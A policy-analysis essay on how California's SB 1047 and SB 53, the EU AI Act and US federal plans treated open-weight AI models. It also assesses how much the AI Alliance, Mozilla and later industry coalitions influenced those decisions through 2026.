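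The last possibility is that the experts spend a few thousand dollars and turn the model into a capable assistant for making a biological weapon. Neither version would have allowed the company to publish the weights unless it had found safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A competitor with an equally capable closed model might still sell access, using identity checks and filters to reduce the risk. If the company published anyway and somebody used a copy to cause mass casualties, the final text allowed a penalty of up to $15 million (10% of the computing cost), plus uncapped damages.

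Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described the problem that remained after the shutdown requirement was dropped. Meta probably could not stop others from removing a model's safeguards, so it might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Some supporters thought the bill should work this way. They and the critics largely agreed about how the bill would affect a dangerous model, but disagreed about whether that effect was desirable.

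The final text gave no numerical definition of "unreasonable risk" and left the middle cases to the courts. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If those developers all kept their weights private and monitored their customers, an open developer's protocol might look inferior. The comparison would not have been conclusive, but a cautious legal department would have taken it into account.

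The bill also contained a version of the marginal-risk test that the Alliance favoured. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But it compared a model only with public sources, so an open model could still have counted as dangerous even if closed models already gave the same help.

### Mozilla and the signatories

On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published with an introduction, they supported his goals and welcomed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill proposed for researchers and start-ups. Their objections were narrower than the Alliance's:

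- "Reasonable assurance" was too vague a standard.
- Developers could not responsibly certify how others would use their models.
- The power to change the compute threshold lacked clear requirements for keeping it up to date.
- The definition of an open-source model left out many models that developers released with legal or technical limits.

To illustrate the second objection, they compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison shows why control is difficult, but ransom notes fell well outside the bill, which concerned mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

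The final text addressed several of these points. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, and dropped the definition of open source. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed on 29 August, acknowledged "many positive changes" to the bill but still expected serious harm to open source. It objected, for example, that the new board would oversee the compute thresholds without a statutory requirement to update them "as AI proves safe". The final text did require annual updates, so that the thresholds would apply to models posing a significant risk. Mozilla could fairly say that this did not guarantee a higher threshold, but it did not mention the requirement.

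Mozilla asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the harm to open source and "pursue alternatives", which in practice meant not signing the bill, though it did not use the word "veto". The AI Alliance later argued more directly that a veto "would allow for a more balanced approach" and repeated its concern about reliance on proprietary systems. Mozilla's statement linked to the signatures of the Joint Statement. House Science Committee Democrats cited the Joint Statement in a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, in which they warned that the bill could cement the dominance of large companies.

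Several prominent signatories of the Joint Statement opposed the bill. Yann LeCun campaigned against it on X, and Andrew Ng celebrated its defeat. EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which also had signatories, negotiated with Wiener, as Mozilla did, so the disagreement among these signatories was mostly over tactics. The bill's best-known scientific supporters, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had not signed the Joint Statement.

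The companies' positions on SB 1047 fit poorly with LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted Congress to act instead. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Google, which sold access to closed models, opposed it along with Meta. If the leading closed developers had seen the bill as a way to eliminate open competitors, more of them would probably have supported it.

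### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected to basing regulation on a model's cost and computation instead of its actual risks. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to The Decoder. This resembles the case for precision regulation. He was still open to state regulation, and thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on "empirical evidence and science", according to Legal Dive.

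Newsom's veto message did not give harm to open models as a reason. Twelve days earlier, he had spoken of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", a remark quoted by the law firm Covington & Burling. That concern probably influenced him, but a law that addressed his formal objection about smaller models would cover many more models, including open ones that SB 1047 left alone.

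*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, published on Ng's teaching site, declared "We won!" and said open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised.

### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office calls it the country's first AI safety law. It took effect in January 2026.

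SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training by the developer. A developer must publish a report with basic information about such a model before or when deploying it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments and any outside testing. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

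The law neither exempts open models nor sets separate rules for them. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers downloads as well as paid access. The security provisions concern "unreleased" weights, so publishing weights does not count as a security failure. A person who fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a frontier developer only if their own training uses enough computation.

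The legislature left the provisions that had caused the dispute over open release out of SB 53, which contains no shutdown duty, no ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks and no duty to prevent harm from derivatives. A large developer that breaks the law, for instance by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $15 million for the $150 million model in the earlier example.

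Meta, a Californian company, published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, more than nine months after SB 53 took effect. This is evidence that the law had not made open release impossible, though the model may have been below the threshold. Meta would have needed to train it on about 400 trillion word fragments to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of training computation, which counts only the 42 billion weights active at a time. Meta had used about 15.6 trillion for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of computation, so it cannot establish whether the model was below the threshold. It gives some support to Newsom's objection that computation is a poor measure of danger, since a strong open model may need much less of it than the law assumes.

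### The European exemption

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation requirement but must meet the other two.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, change and share the model. A licence like Llama 2's probably fails this test because it restricts use by very large companies. The provider need not publish the training data, so the exemption's conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

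The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That is well above the European threshold, but SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

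The provider of a model above the threshold must test it, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Act does not require a shutdown switch or forbid open release. But the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall cannot remove copies that people already have, a problem the Alliance had also raised about American guidance.

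Meta kept its image-processing Llama models from European users in 2024 and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' personal data, so Meta's decision is evidence that European regulation can delay open models, but only weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

### How far the claim held

| Text | Large models it covers | Condition for publishing the weights | Open models shut out |
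|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or keep the ability to shut the model down | Dangerous models, and probably those whose safety was uncertain |
| SB 1047, final | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Test the model and take reasonable care, including over derivatives | Models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe |
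| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information | None by law |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | None automatically, but the Commission can intervene |

The coalitions' claim was strongest against the April text of SB 1047. Its shutdown definition would probably have kept an open developer from publishing a model unless the developer could prove that others would not misuse it. The amendments made the claim much weaker. Mozilla was right that some uncertainty remained for developers near the line, and the chilling effect is hard to measure because the law never took effect. But a company whose model passed the tests after expert fine-tuning could have published it.

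The final bill would still have treated two equally capable models differently when a closed developer could control a danger that an open developer could not. The coalitions saw this as discrimination against open release, while the bill's supporters thought it reflected a real difference in risk. SB 53 avoided the dispute by requiring disclosure instead of setting a safety standard for release. A developer could therefore publish a model it had found to be dangerous, provided it followed its own framework and reported the risks honestly.

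## What the coalitions changed

By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing the weights of powerful general-purpose models. Both coalitions wanted that result, but so did richer and better-connected groups, and some officials held the same view before anyone lobbied them. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the coalitions influenced policy. Better evidence would be an official citing one of them, or a policy change that no one else had requested.

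### Decisions from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Decision | Effect on open models | What the coalitions had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Neutral: a study of open weights, and reports on very large models | Nothing yet; the Joint Statement came out a day later |
| 8 Dec 2023 | Provisional deal on the EU's AI Act | Favourable, except for models with systemic risk | The Joint Statement took no position; the AI Alliance was three days old |
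| 30 July 2024 | NTIA report | Favourable: no restrictions for now | Both wanted marginal risk as the standard |
| 29 Sept 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Favourable | The Alliance favoured a veto and Mozilla "alternatives"; House Science Committee Democrats cited the Joint Statement |
| 13 Jan 2025 | Commerce Department export rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May | Favourable: licences for some closed weights, none for published ones | Mozilla's joint letter of 2024 opposed broad export controls on weights |
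| 23 July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan | Favourable | The Alliance had sent detailed requests in March |
| 29 Sept 2025 | California's SB 53 | Light burden: disclosure and incident reports | Both had opposed the heavier duties in SB 1047 |
| Dec 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Some burden: safety plans and incident reports | The Alliance was still urging lawmakers to rethink it in April 2026 |
| Nov 2026 | House Republicans' report on Chinese models (recommendations only) | Mixed: less use of Chinese models, support for American ones | The Alliance had asked for public computing power and federal purchasing |

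The House Democrats' letter is the clearest official citation of either coalition, but the California Assembly still passed SB 1047. Governor Newsom named neither Mozilla nor the Alliance in his veto message.

### Who else wanted the same thing

In Brussels, national governments had far more power than either coalition. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to exempt open-source AI components, but not foundation models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. Those three represented almost half, so they needed only one ally. The negotiators kept binding rules but gave open foundation models without systemic risk a partial exemption. Mozilla's connection to this outcome is Jean-Noël Barrot, the French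 minister who signed the Joint Statement. The statement gave him allies, but it probably did not influence his government, which already had its position.

The specific change that Mozilla has the best claim to was in California. In August 2024, a week after Mozilla objected to "reasonable assurance" as a standard, an Assembly committee replaced it with "reasonable care". But Anthropic had sent Wiener its own list of amendments in July, and he mentioned Anthropic, not Mozilla, when he announced the changes. The veto had even more backers. Besides the AI companies and investors that opposed the bill, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it ill-informed, and eight other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. The coalitions added to this pressure, but Newsom would have faced most of it without them.

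The coalitions were also small lobbies. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024, while the AI Alliance had no body that could lobby freely until June 2025.

NTIA asked in February 2024, before either coalition replied, how the risks of public weights compared with those of private ones. The coalitions therefore supported this comparative method but did not introduce it. When NTIA published its report, the AI Alliance pointed out that the report was consistent with the Alliance's comment and with a recent Federal Trade Commission statement that open weights could reduce costs and widen choice. Because two agencies and many commenters agreed, nobody can isolate the effect of one comment.

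American policy moved further in January 2025 than it had after any of the coalitions' letters, and the officials involved did not need Mozilla or IBM to persuade them. Donald Trump took office, revoked Biden's order and three days later gave his staff 180 days to write a new plan. His vice president, JD Vance, had argued as a senator that large companies wanted safety rules to entrench themselves, which is close to Yann LeCun's accusation of 2023. Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan, had written against SB 1047. The White House adviser David Sacks has publicly championed open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

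On the first day of Trump's second term, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a step-by-step reasoning model. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. The release strengthened the case for openness and the case for restrictions. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek's app gathered Americans' data for China and called for tighter export controls, according to CyberScoop. Others decided that America needed strong open models of its own. Sam Altman wrote on 31 January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. Neither coalition had got a comparable admission from a closed developer. In August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

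### The Alliance's requests and the Action Plan

The AI Alliance sent its requests to the government on 14 March 2025, during the public consultation on the new plan. It argued that open models would spread productivity gains to more firms, since a small company can adapt a free model far more cheaply than it can train one. It also appealed to the rivalry with China, citing a newspaper article on whether Chinese open-source AI would end American supremacy.

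The National Science Foundation, a founding member of the Alliance, helped run the consultation for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). That gave the Alliance no obvious advantage, because the White House wrote the plan and received more than 10,000 comments. The plan compares with the Alliance's requests as follows.

| Request, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
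| Tell agencies not to prefer proprietary models, and give open models priority where feasible | A purchasing toolbox that lets agencies choose among models, with no priority for open ones | Not adopted |
| Work with Congress to make the National AI Research Resource permanent through a bill called the CREATE AI Act | A "lean and sustainable" operation to follow the existing pilot, with more computing power from private firms; no call for the bill | Partly adopted |
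| Put no export controls on open models | No such controls; a programme to export American hardware, models and software to allies | Adopted in effect |
| Invest in testbeds and keep government expertise on national-security risks | Testbeds, and security evaluations of frontier models by the Commerce Department | Adopted in broad terms |

The plan also endorsed open models in general. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, it said such models could become global standards in business and research and therefore had "geostrategic" value. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American openness.

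The Alliance did worst on procurement, where its request would have affected government spending. Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership* describes an accompanying executive order on buying language models, which concerned their ideological neutrality, not their openness. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency agreed deals for ChatGPT and Claude, both closed, at one dollar per agency, which left free models with little price advantage. It added Llama to its approved tools in September.

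In 2020, well before the Alliance existed, Congress set up a task force to design the research resource, and the pilot began in January 2024. On export controls, the Alliance asked the new administration not to take a step that even Biden's officials had declined to take. Neither result is strong evidence of the Alliance's influence. That influence should show most clearly in requests that few others were making, and its request for priority in procurement came closest to that.

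### Mozilla and the Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In a blog post as it closed, Mozilla contrasted it with the summit at Bletchley Park, where people had treated open-source AI as a risk. Mozilla wrote that people in Paris increasingly recognised that openness was essential to safety and the public interest. As evidence, it cited speeches in favour of open-source AI by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, among other things. Mozilla also welcomed Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that started with $400 million.

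The tone did change, but Mozilla was a participant, and its account left out some of the reasons. The host government wanted to promote Mistral and attract investment in data centres, and DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks earlier. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the meeting a "missed opportunity", saying it had paid too little attention to the dangers of more powerful systems. Campaigners, including Mozilla, had used the same phrase about the Bletchley Park summit because they thought it had paid too much attention to those dangers.

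ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools for online platforms and AI developers, launched at the Paris summit with support from OpenAI, Google and others. Its founding president was Camille François, whose name comes first on the Joint Statement. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, which partnered with Mozilla on the statement, had incubated ROOST, and the Columbia Convening of November 2024 had worked on the same problem of scattered and incompatible tools. OpenAI later worked with ROOST on an open-weight model that classifies harmful content. People and institutions from the coalition clearly brought ROOST about, though it is a much smaller achievement than a change in the law.

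### The industry letter of July 2026

Washington reportedly considered restrictions around the release of Kimi K3, including trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order on open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. The industry letter defending open weights came out on 24 July with 25 signatories. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had shepherded it. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made it the first post on his new X account.

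At least nine of the 25 signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had ties to the coalitions of 2023. Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation, Meta and ServiceNow were founding members of the AI Alliance. Mozilla organised the Joint Statement, and people from Mistral and a16z signed it. The AI Alliance did not sign the 2026 document.

The new industry letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but no university or digital rights group. In 2023, such organizations had supplied 26 of the 82 names that Mozilla displayed.

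Its safety argument was more careful than the Joint Statement's. The signatories conceded that open weights have "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They claimed that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one harms everyone who uses it. This is a fair point, but it also applies to open models. If most firms download the same model, they share its flaws, and nobody can make them install a correction.

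Mozilla and the other signatories of the 2026 letter asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training data and tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Mark Surman's programme for Mozilla in November 2023 had combined open source with a privacy law, shared liability and binding duties on developers. The letter includes none of those last three. Mozilla had not necessarily abandoned them, since a joint letter contains only what every signatory accepts, but officials who read it would not learn that one signatory wanted more regulation.

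American companies were still using Chinese models widely in November, so the feared ban had not happened. The letter may have helped, but Sacks was already arguing for open models within the administration, and a ban would have raised AI costs for many businesses.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance of 2023. Cybersecurity Dive counted 37 companies at the launch, and by 4 August the group had more than 120 members. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. At least nine founders of the AI Alliance joined: Anyscale, Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, LangChain, the Linux Foundation, Red Hat and ServiceNow. Mozilla, Mistral and EleutherAI also joined. Meta is not on the published list.

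In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the group begins its case with the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, when Hugging Face's security team had to turn to an open-weight model. The founders argue that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and that attackers will find powerful AI whether or not developers publish weights. They conclude that regulators should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and avoid blanket restrictions.

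The incident supports the need for such models, but the slogan is too simple because both sides can use the same weights. The founders also present the choice as one for "the United States and its partners", although the model that helped Hugging Face was Chinese. A policy that promoted American open models while blocking Chinese ones would have denied Hugging Face the model in the founders' own example.

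The group has begun some practical work. In Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published in August, members proposed to collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn those affected and publish lessons from recurring failures. SAFE is only a set of guidelines, unlike the reporting duty in California's SB 53, but it also covers near misses. Nvidia also listed dozens of free security tools from members. Mozilla's subsidiary Mozilla.ai offers software that lets developers combine content filters from several suppliers, which addresses a complaint raised at Mozilla's second Convening.

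Mozilla does not claim credit for the group's creation. Raffi Krikorian, its chief technology officer, said in Artifacts' *Open it up* that he was sad it had taken "a major breach and a major model drop" to force a discussion that, by his account, years of advocacy had failed to bring about.

### Proposals at the end of 2026

House Republicans spent much of 2026 investigating American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. They published a report in November, which Uren (2026) describes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per word fragment. The committees recommended a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation tools and guaranteed federal purchases.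 They also wanted lawful access to American frontier models for training, which would in effect give American developers a legal form of distillation.

Two of these proposals closely resemble the Alliance's requests of March 2025, including the one on procurement that the White House had passed over. The committees, however, gave dependence on China as their reason. A separate House bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The AI Alliance can reasonably say that it had already put forward ideas lawmakers later wanted.

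Other bills would burden open developers. Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, with state AI laws overridden, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two more:

- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. For an open model, such an order could stop further downloads from the developer but could not reach existing copies.
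- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Its effect on open models depends on whether a downloaded copy still counts as the developer's system, the same question that troubled the April 2024 text of SB 1047.

Krikorian thought that banning open models would be "questionably legal" and would not stop criminals. He thought it would also keep law-abiding users unaware of the models until a breach, whereas people who acknowledge the models can build filters and detection tools for them. His argument is strong against a ban on using models that are already public, but weaker against the Senate draft, because a power to block a model before release would apply while the public has no copies.

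Krikorian also regarded the dominance of Chinese firms among the best open models as a concentration risk, like the dominance of American firms among closed ones. A survey for Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report suggests another obstacle. He said that about 70% of the developers surveyed had tried to build something with open-source AI, but only about 30% of those, or about 21% of everyone surveyed, had put it into production. He blamed tools that are hard to use, a problem that no change in the law would fix.

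The AI Alliance's planned campaign, which included a Washington event on open source and American leadership in AI, competed for attention with larger groups. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a much older trade association, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving closed developers relief from antitrust law, so that they could cooperate on security, in return for regular open-weight releases that had passed independent risk evaluations. Unlike the coalitions' requests, this would address the problem that American firms publish strong models only when it suits them.

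In Europe, the AI Act kept its open-source exemption, and the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress and a majority of governorships in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought the states might move faster than Congress. They also reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force.

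Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. His programme includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them. He already knows the coalitions' main objection, which concerns downloaded copies of models, from SB 1047.
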